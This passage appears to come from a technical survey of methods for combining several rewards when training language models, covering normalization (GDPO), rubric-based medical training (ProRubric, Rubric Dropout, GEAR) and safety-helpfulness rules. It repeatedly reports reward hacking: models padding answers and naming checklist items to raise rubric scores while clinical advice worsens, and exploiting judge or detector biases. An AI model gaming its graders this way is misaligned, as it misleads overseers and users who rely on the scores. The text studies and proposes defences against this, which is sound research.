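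*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem with summing first. Suppose the shop's model writes two replies, each of which can earn one point for accuracy and one for friendliness. The last two columns give the replies' advantages, calculated with n − 1 in the standard deviation, as in the paper.

| Reply 1 earns | Reply 2 earns | Sum, then normalize | Normalize, then sum |
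|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Friendliness | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Nothing | Both | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Accuracy | Both | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

Summing first produces the same training signal in every row, because GRPO divides the difference between the totals by their spread. GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, normalizes each reward within the group, multiplies it by its weight, and adds:

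advantage = w₁ × (r₁ − mean₁)/SD₁ + … + wₙ × (rₙ − meanₙ)/SDₙ.

A second normalization, over the whole training batch, keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. Earning both points instead of none now gives a reply twice the signal that earning one does.

The order of summing and normalizing also matters when totals are equal. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), who train image-captioning models in *BalCapRL*, prove that summing first makes all combinations of rewards with the same total indistinguishable. That isn't always a defect, since a designer who adds two rewards has chosen to value a point of each equally. Normalizing first makes their relative value depend on rarity instead. If one of four replies earns a point only for accuracy, two earn a point only for friendliness and one earns nothing, summing first gives the first three an advantage of 0.50 each. Normalizing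 first gives the accurate reply 0.63 and the friendly ones 0.37 each, because fewer replies were accurate.

Some combinations of rewards stay indistinguishable either way. Liu and colleagues describe three answers, two that earn only the first reward and one that earns only the second. They state that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalized rewards cancel exactly.

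In their experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO on both rewards. Each cell below gives the result with GRPO and then with GDPO.

| Task and model | Correctness | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% → 32.8% | Correct format: 76.3% → 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% → 29.4% | Too long: 10.8% → 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 54.6% → 56.9% | Too long: 2.5% → 0.1% |
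| CodeContests programming, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 63.2% → 65.8% | Too long: 14.2% → 14.3% |

Before training, the two mathematics models had solved 29.8 and 63.7 per cent of the AIME problems, with most answers over the length limit. GDPO therefore reduced the accuracy lost to shorter answers but did not raise accuracy above its starting level. Under both methods, the models reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, raising GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

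Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, compared normalizing two rewards before summing them with summing them first, holding everything else fixed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics without an answer key. One reward measured how many of seven sampled solutions reached the same answer, and the other measured the model's confidence in its own words. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 73.0 per cent with normalization first and 69.4 per cent with summing first. By step 280, it had fallen to 67.2 and 46.5 per cent respectively. With summing first, the confidence reward influenced the model 10 to 20 times as strongly as the agreement reward, despite their equal weights.

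### What normalization cannot fix

In both the translation and the confidence experiments, the reward that was easier to game also had the larger spread, so normalizing reduced its influence. If the easier-to-game reward has the smaller spread, normalizing increases its influence. In the normal model from the first section, A is quality plus noise and B is unrelated to quality. Normalizing both gives a best-of-16 gain of 0.88 whatever B's original spread. If B has a standard deviation of 3, the raw sum gains only 0.53, so normalizing helps. If B's standard deviation is 0.3, the raw sum gains 1.22, and normalizing reduces the gain by more than a quarter.

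Rare successes have the same effect. When half the replies in a group of 16 pass a check, normalization puts them about 2 units ahead of the rest. When only one passes, its lead is about 4 units, so if it passed by a trick, the trick gets twice the reinforcement.

Normalization can cancel the small coefficient a designer gives to a reward they don't fully trust. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this for agents that received a small extra reward at each step. Changing the extra reward's coefficient over a tenfold range had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting. GDPO avoids this problem if the designer applies the coefficient after normalizing.

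Dividing by a small spread also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, the minimum error in the training update is inversely proportional to their variance. Dividing by small gains in rubric judging causes similar damage.

Equal influence does not guarantee stable training. Joarder and colleagues normalized each reward, but their model's GSM8K accuracy still fell from 56.6 to 1.1 per cent within 20 steps. They needed an additional penalty on a small share of the words to prevent this collapse.

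Normalized scores can still compensate for one another, and Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* why this favours easy rewards. If correctness and brevity each earn one point, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. The short answer gets its point every time, while an attempt at a correct one sometimes fails, so the short answer has the higher expected reward. They prove that, in a simplified setting, training then converges on the easy behaviour even if the model starts out preferring the harder one. The proof does not cover the minimum or the product, which would give the short wrong answer nothing. In their experiments with language models, normalizing each reward led to the same kind of collapse. Giving credit for brevity only to correct answers raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved within four attempts from 22.0 per cent, under simple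 addition, to 58.1 per cent.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' record of training runs, recommends the same condition after four failed attempts with GDPO. It attributes the first failure, with five rewards, to dilution. Ichihara's formula gives each of five uncorrelated normalized rewards a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage, so correctness has no more influence than any other reward. Two of the other runs crashed or ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence about normalization itself.

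Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the weights during training instead. Their method gives more weight to rewards that lag, fluctuate or stop improving, and less to those near their maximum. They report better results than with fixed weights, including when they combined the method with GDPO. An easy reward such as brevity would lose weight once the model had mastered it, but a reward that fluctuates because its judge is unreliable would gain weight.

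## Clinical advice trained on a weighted checklist

Most experiments in the previous section combined two or three rewards, but a rubric for a medical question may combine thirty, and many of them are far easier to earn than the one for sending a patient to hospital in time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures how a model's medical advice changes when it trains on the weighted sum of the scores from such a rubric.

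The reward for an answer is the rubric score from the first section,

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_m s_m) / W,

where sᵢ is the judge's 1 or 0 for criterion i and W is the sum of the positive weights. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, with GRPO for 300 steps on medical questions with about 30 criteria each. They ran the main experiments three times with different random seeds.

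They then scored the model on two measures from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria from physicians. Rubric coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation. It resembles the training reward and is the figure that published work usually reports. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of consensus criteria, which practising physicians wrote and which were not used in training. These measure whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Appropriateness is therefore the reference measure. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers on both measures.

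### More points, worse advice

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. All three runs showed this pattern, as did a model with 8 billion parameters, whose appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. When the researchers repeated the training and scored the model on 300 questions, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

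The answers also grew about fourfold, from an average of 3,000 characters to 11,700. In one HealthBench case, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One criterion requires an emergency referral that is concise and direct enough not to distract the user from seeking care. The other requires the answer to ask for the missing facts that determine whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for each likely situation.

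The decline also appeared when the judges had no criteria. The researchers gave pairs of answers to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna in both orders and counted only the pairs where the judge chose the same answer both times. The untrained model won 66 per cent of these pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 94 per cent with GPT-5.6-luna.

### What each criterion pays

Let pᵢ be the probability that an answer meets criterion i. Ignoring the clipping at 0 and 1, the expected reward is

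E[R] = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_m p_m) / W.

Raising pᵢ therefore increases the score at the rate wᵢ/W, no matter how hard the criterion is or how bad the rest of the answer is. In one training example, a person asks about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing concrete warning signs earns 10 points. Stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the person has just said, earns 8, and a model can learn to do this much more easily.

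GRPO strengthens this tendency. If none of the eight sampled answers makes the right emergency decision, that criterion contributes nothing to the update, while easy criteria that only some answers meet still contribute.

Now suppose that several criteria form a group, which earns its total weight G only if all of them hold. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the same as taking the minimum or the product within the group. If the criteria hold independently, the group's expected contribution is

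(G/W) × (product of all the p's in the group),

and raising pᵢ pays at the rate

(G/W) × (product of the other p's in the group).

The following invented group has three criteria with a weight of 5 each, in a rubric with a total weight of 30.

| Criterion | Probability of meeting it | Rate under the sum | Rate in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend urgent care | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.225 |
| List warning signs | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.090 |
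| Advise rest | 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.050 |

Within the group, a criterion's rate is inversely proportional to the probability that the model meets it, so the criterion met least often has the highest rate. If the model never recommended urgent care, meeting the other two criteria would add nothing to the group's score. The rubric still adds the groups' scores together, so a high score in one group can make up for a failure in another.

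The researchers compared three alternatives to the plain sum. The first groups the original criteria word for word and tells the judge that all the criteria in a group must hold. The second, implicit aggregation, has the judge read the whole checklist and return one score. It comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal and colleagues, which calls the weighted sum explicit aggregation.

The third is the researchers' own method, ProRubric. A language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups based on phases of care, such as ruling out emergencies and planning tests. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition that fails the group whatever else the answer contains. For the car accident, the groups cover emergency recognition (weight 59), possible causes (118), tests (36) and clear communication (20). The emergency group fails if the answer presents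 the situation as non-urgent.

Before training any model with these rewards, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | One holistic score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
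| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming an item added 7.3 points, about as much as two criteria in a rubric with 30 equal ones. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 0.9, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. Dropping the advice and adding a name would therefore raise the score. Grouping removed the reward for adding names, but none of the alternatives heavily penalized deleting the key advice.

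### Training with the same criteria and other rules

The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model after training with each reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
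| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

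Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the sum, and all three grouped runs scored higher than every run with the sum. This is the clearest evidence that the combining rule matters. Holistic scoring recovered slightly more, but it may have changed more than the rule. The judge deducted 4.5 points for a needless test even though, according to the researchers, no criterion forbade one, so it had evidently applied standards from outside the checklist.

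Length alone does not explain the loss. Halving the limit on answer length made answers 42 per cent shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points, while ProRubric's longer answers scored much higher. However, even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, gave no credit for formatting or duplicates, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness did not improve. Critical criteria made up only 13.5 per cent of the checklist, so if the original weights were roughly equal, the new ones gave critical criteria only about 38 per cent of the positive weight. A more extreme reweighting might have worked better.

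With the weighted sum, any KL penalty strong enough to restore most of the appropriateness also prevented most of the gain in coverage. With ProRubric, a penalty a quarter as strong preserved nearly as much appropriateness and more of the coverage gain.

The researchers also fine-tuned the same model, without using a reward, on RubricHub's published example answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage matched ProRubric's. Choosing among a few answers by rubric score therefore need not harm the model the way training on the score did. But a more capable model may have written the examples, and the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

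### Where the case for grouping weakens

None of the combining rules restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. ProRubric ended 17.3 points below it, and its answers were more than three times as long. Adding correct material that no criterion requires still raises the reward, because it can help satisfy another group of criteria.

Requiring an answer to meet every criterion in a group is not essential either. When the judge scored each ProRubric group from 0 to 3 instead, the results hardly changed. Under all the successful rules, no single criterion earns points by itself. Strictness can also do harm. In the car accident example, an answer that sends the person to hospital but doesn't tell them not to eat or drink fails the whole emergency group and loses 59 points. Putting every criterion into one group gave GRPO little to learn from, because all the sampled answers to a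 prompt received the same reward in about two thirds of cases.

The effect also varies by subject. The researchers compared four domains using different appropriateness criteria: whether an answer addresses the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids redundancy and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the change from the untrained model, averaged over three runs.

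| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved under the plain sum, and the researchers don't settle on a reason. In science, where criteria often demand a derivation instead of a mention, grouping the original criteria, using a holistic score, and rewriting the criteria one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points. ProRubric, which both rewrites and groups the criteria, recovered 7.5, so the benefit in science depended on combining the two.

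All these scores come from language models. On HealthBench's test of judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62, close to the 0.65 between physicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On complex responses, its agreement fell to 0.45, against 0.57 between physicians. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also generated ProRubric's group descriptions, but regenerating them with another model changed appropriateness by less than two points.

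The size of the loss depends heavily on the judge. When the judge was Doubao-lite, from the same model family as the training judge, the loss under the weighted sum was 8.2 points instead of 28.1. GPT-5.6-luna rated all the alternatives above the sum, but it scored the word-for-word grouping higher than ProRubric (22.4 against 20.3), so the advantage of rewriting in medicine is uncertain. In blind comparisons with the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80 per cent.

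### Missing criteria as a rival explanation

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found that training on rubrics could produce answers that scored higher but read worse. They attributed the problem to judges that wrongly mark criteria as met and to rubrics that omit important faults.

To separate the two, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then checked the results on the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated

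exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria.

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger judge it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend.

The problem persisted with a stronger judge. In that medical run, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

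Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded the presence of something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they trained each configuration only once. They also used a weighted sum throughout, so it is unclear from their results whether the criteria or the combining rule is at fault.

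*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides evidence for both explanations. Grouping the criteria without changing them improved the results, so missing criteria are not the whole cause. But the researchers also added one criterion to each checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum, almost as much as grouping did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. Each change recovers roughly a third of the loss, and ProRubric with the added criterion still ends 11 points below the untrained model. The added criterion checks much the same things as the physicians' criteria, so its gains probably overstate what better rubric writing can achieve.

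Both ProRubric and the word-for-word grouping also rely on the judge to give a single verdict on several requirements, which judges often get wrong. Among 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most common error, in 32.9 per cent of cases, was passing a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. A program could instead collect a verdict on each criterion and multiply them, but then the errors would accumulate. If a judge is right about each criterion 92 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it is right about all seven criteria in a group only 56 per cent of the time.

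*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that Mahmoud and colleagues do not explain what makes judges exploitable, and studies this by giving judges known biases. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), models exploited six of eight injected biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

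### Removing criteria at random

A model can exploit an easy criterion more reliably when that criterion counts at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a new random share, f, of the criteria at each training step and computes the weighted sum from the rest, keeping at least three. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

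This barely changes what a criterion pays on average. Let cᵢ be criterion i's contribution to an answer's lead over the average answer to the same prompt. If each criterion stays with probability 1 − f, the lead, before GRPO divides by the spread, has

mean = (1 − f) × (sum of the c's)

variance = f(1 − f) × (sum of the squared c's).

Suppose one answer leads by 5 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2.5, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first and only 1.1 for the second, so training receives a steadier signal in favour of the broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition. On average, a high score on one criterion can still offset low scores on others. The noise also affects a lead on one critical criterion just as it affects a lead gained through one trick. Yang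 and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that should never be dropped, but did not test this.

GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the reference scores. With the full medical rubric, the larger model's reference score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72 per cent. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's reference scores on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

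| Criteria removed | HealthBench-Hard, peak | Late | ResearchQA, peak | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did little to raise the peak. A developer who could run the reference judge during training would do better to stop training at the peak score, even without dropout. Removing 60 per cent of the medical criteria lowered the late score to 27.7. Giving more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differed lowered it to 27.0, perhaps because those were the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

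The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. With the 4-billion-parameter model, removing half the criteria raised the late score from 23.2 to 26.2 in one run, but a second run with the same setting reached only 23.1. Almost every other setting was run only once. The science gains of 6 to 7 points with the larger model are more convincing.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken random removal. If three criteria reward the same thing and each is removed independently half the time, all three are removed together only 12.5 per cent of the time. One medical rubric in the training data covers the typical age at which children get a particular elbow injury. Several of its 16 criteria restate the age range, and another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Yang and colleagues group criteria with similar wording and remove whole groups, which raised late scores by 0.8 to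 2.8 points over independent removal. But the largest gain came from the later pair of medical runs with the 4-billion-parameter model. In the earlier pair, independent removal did better, 26.2 to 25.1.

### Making credit depend on other criteria

Another approach keeps the criteria separate but reduces the credit for a criterion when one it depends on fails. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example that an answer should earn little credit for using evidence well if its facts are wrong. Likewise, a penalty for omitting a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives clinical advice.

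In their method, GEAR, a language model reads each rubric before training and marks which criteria depend on which. Each dependency has a retention factor λ, the share of credit that survives if the earlier criterion fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the later criterion applies only when the earlier one holds. The judge gives each criterion a score p between 0 and 1. Starting with criteria that depend on nothing, whose adjusted score q equals p, the program computes

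qᵢ = pᵢ × product over prerequisites j of [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ].

It then takes the usual weighted sum, using q instead of p. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for using evidence and 0.3 for correct facts, a strong prerequisite for using evidence. The adjusted score for using evidence is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. An ordinary weighted sum would count the full 0.9, and a hard gate would count none of it once the judge had rejected the facts. Weak use of evidence does not cancel the credit for correct facts, as it does in a ProRubric group.

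Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on medical, writing and legal rubrics. The table gives average scores over the three benchmarks, assigned by a larger judge than the one used in training.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, dependencies written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

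Writing the dependencies into the criteria achieved about half of GEAR's improvement, so part of the gain came from clearer criteria. The choice of dependencies also matters, because assigning them at random scored 55.8 on the medical benchmark, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7, while GEAR reached 62.9. Human reviewers accepted 91.7 per cent of 180 sampled dependencies that the language model had marked, but they did not check how many it had missed.

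The hard gates did worse than the sum, and Lv and colleagues suspect this was because one mistaken verdict often cancelled credit an answer deserved. In 300 cases with human labels, GEAR kept 65 per cent of the dependent credit it should have kept, compared with 23 per cent under hard gates.

These benchmark scores measure success on the same kinds of rubrics that the models trained on, as coverage does in the clinical study, so they don't show whether GEAR would prevent the loss on separate physician criteria. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, human evaluators preferred GEAR to the weighted sum in 72.9 per cent of the pairs that were not ties. However, they judged how well the answers appeared to fit the rubric, and no domain experts checked the facts.

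## Switches, products and vetoes in safety training

Developers of chat assistants often combine only two scores, safety and helpfulness, but these conflict more sharply than most rubric criteria. The most helpful answer to a dangerous question may also be the most harmful, and a bare refusal is safe but useless. In a weighted sum, a high enough helpfulness score can offset a safety violation, so developers have tried rules that limit or forbid this trade-off.

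### Llama 2's switch and OpenAI's fitted weights

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open chat models, describes two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Helpfulness comparisons made up only a tenth of the safety model's training data. During reinforcement learning, only one of the two scores counted for any given answer:

S = safety score, for a flagged prompt or if the safety score is below 0.15

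S = helpfulness score, otherwise.

Each answer's reward uses only one of the two scores, so the other cannot add to it. But the reward jumps at the safety threshold. On an unflagged prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, and 0.9 if its safety score is 0.15. Raising the safety score further does not increase the reward. On a flagged prompt, the helpfulness score does not count, so a bare refusal can beat a useful answer that is almost as safe.

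OpenAI published an additive method the following year. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted more control than human preference labels gave them. Some of their annotators, for instance, had favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. The method keeps a reward model trained only on helpfulness and adds weighted rule checks:

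total reward = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N.

Most of the features φ are probabilities. For some, a language model grader estimates the probability that a statement such as "the response contains a short apology" is true. Others give the probability that an answer belongs to a class such as "ideal" or "unacceptable". Each of these class probabilities is the product of the probabilities of the statements that define the class, so the sum contains products. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with empathy.

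Mu and colleagues fitted the weights in four steps:

1. They wrote the policy as yes-or-no statements, with rules for ranking combinations of them.
2. They labeled 518 answers by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched the labels well.
3. They had a language model write answers of known rank. For a request that it should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one answer with the forbidden content.
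4. They fitted the weights so that the total reward put these answers in the intended order.

The instructions that produce the answers in step 3 determine their order, so no one has to rank them. The invented scores below show what the weights must achieve.

| Answer | Reward model | Refuses (weight 4) | Judgmental (weight −1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
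| Judgmental refusal | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Forbidden content | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The helpfulness model scores the forbidden answer 2.5 points above the ideal refusal, so refusing must add more than 2.5 points for the refusal to rank first. A weight of 2 is too small. Even with a weight of 4, a high enough helpfulness score can still make up for failing to refuse. If training later produces a forbidden answer that the reward model scores at 5, that answer beats the ideal refusal.

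Mu and colleagues summarize their results with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of safety and usefulness, which is low if either is low. Their method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety labels and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. Their model was about as safe as the one trained on human labels, so its higher score came mainly from refusing fewer harmless requests. The method needs a capable grader. Accuracy on the hand-labeled statements ranged from 43.8 per cent for the smallest grader to 93.6 per cent for the largest.

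### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

In 2025, OpenAI described a reward that multiplies the two scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, present it as part of the training of GPT-5. The reward for an answer is

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A fully compliant answer has s = 1, a severe or definite violation has s = 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

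The earlier approach trained models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. This made them too sensitive to small differences in wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting material used in fireworks, but refused a blunter request for the same information. The new reward depends on the answer instead of the user's apparent intent.

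Suppose a customer tells the shop they can't open a safe and asks how to get in. They may own the safe or have stolen it. The shop's model writes three replies, and their scores are made up for this example.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Switch, flagged prompt | Switch, unflagged | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for forcing the lock | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.20 |
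| General advice on lockouts | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.575 | 0.28 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.10 |

The switch picks the refusal if the prompt is flagged and the full instructions if it isn't. The full instructions have a slightly higher average than the other replies, and a weighted sum selects the general advice only if safety has between 52 and 56 per cent of the weight. The product selects the general advice. Like the log-sigmoid sums used to combine reward models, it ranks a reply highly only if neither score is low.

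The product still lets helpfulness make up for some loss of safety. In the example, the full instructions would win if their safety score rose above 0.28. Even at 0.2, GRPO would hardly discourage them. Their advantage would be +0.09, compared with +1.18 for the winning reply and −1.27 for the bare refusal, so training would mainly make bare refusals rarer. If the safety model scored the full instructions at 0, their advantage would fall to −1.09. The rule therefore relies on the safety model to score clear violations near zero.

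Counting indirect help toward the helpfulness score may matter as much as multiplying the scores. If the refusal also explained how to get the code reset with proof of purchase, its helpfulness might rise to 0.5. It would then win under both the product (0.50) and the average (0.75).

Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which were meant to differ only in their safety training. An automated grader scored answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among answers the grader considered safe, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point out of four on malicious ones. Part of the rise on malicious prompts comes from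 the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a reply with concrete, appropriate alternatives 3.

External reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The last column excludes ties.

| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Similar models, refusal training against safe-completions | 87% against 90% | 30% against 53% |
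| o3 against GPT-5 Thinking | 85% against 90% | 32% against 56% |

Violations also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. These two models differ in many ways besides safety training, but the matched pair showed a similar shift. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the matched model trained with safe-completions was slightly less safe than its counterpart, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to additional low-severity failures. Multiplying the scores could encourage such failures, because a slight violation lowers the product only a little.

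These results support the training method as a whole, but they cannot show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the scores. This is because the new method also taught the model, before reinforcement learning, to choose among a direct answer, a restricted answer and a refusal with alternatives.

### A veto that cannot become a reward

A product reduces the reward gradually as safety falls, whereas a veto applies a fixed consequence when a check fails. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use a veto that cancels only part of the reward to counter known exploits. They first trained FLUX.2-dev, an image generator, with three rewards. One predicts which image people would prefer, the second checks for requested content, and the third penalizes unwanted additions when the prompt requires strict adherence.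 They standardize each reward before adding them.

They then examined 205 failures of the trained model and found two recurring exploits. The model added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted toward photographic realism even when the prompt specified a style such as storybook illustration. They built a detector for each and trained a second model with this adjustment:

adjusted preference = z − v × max(z, 0).

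Here z is the standardized preference reward, and v is 1 if a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. If an image has garbled text, a preference reward of 1.5 drops to 0, while a reward of −0.8 stays at −0.8. Multiplying the preference reward by zero instead would raise −0.8 to 0, which would reward the exploit.

The veto is one-sided in that avoiding an exploit earns no reward. If clean images earned points, the model could learn to satisfy the detector to collect them, making the detector another component that can be gamed. Clean images still gain relative to vetoed ones because training compares images made for the same prompt. A clean image with a preference reward of 0.5 moves ahead of the garbled one that had 1.5 before the veto. The detector has no further effect once the exploit no longer raises the preference reward above zero.

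The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the original FLUX.2-dev, so 50 means no improvement. Ban and colleagues used two judges, and for the preference reward they used either their own Arena model or the public PickScore.

| Treatment of exploits | Gemini judge, Arena | Gemini judge, PickScore | GPT-5.4 judge, Arena | GPT-5.4 judge, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
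| No detectors | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| Points for passing the detectors | 52.6 | 41.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| One-sided veto | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |

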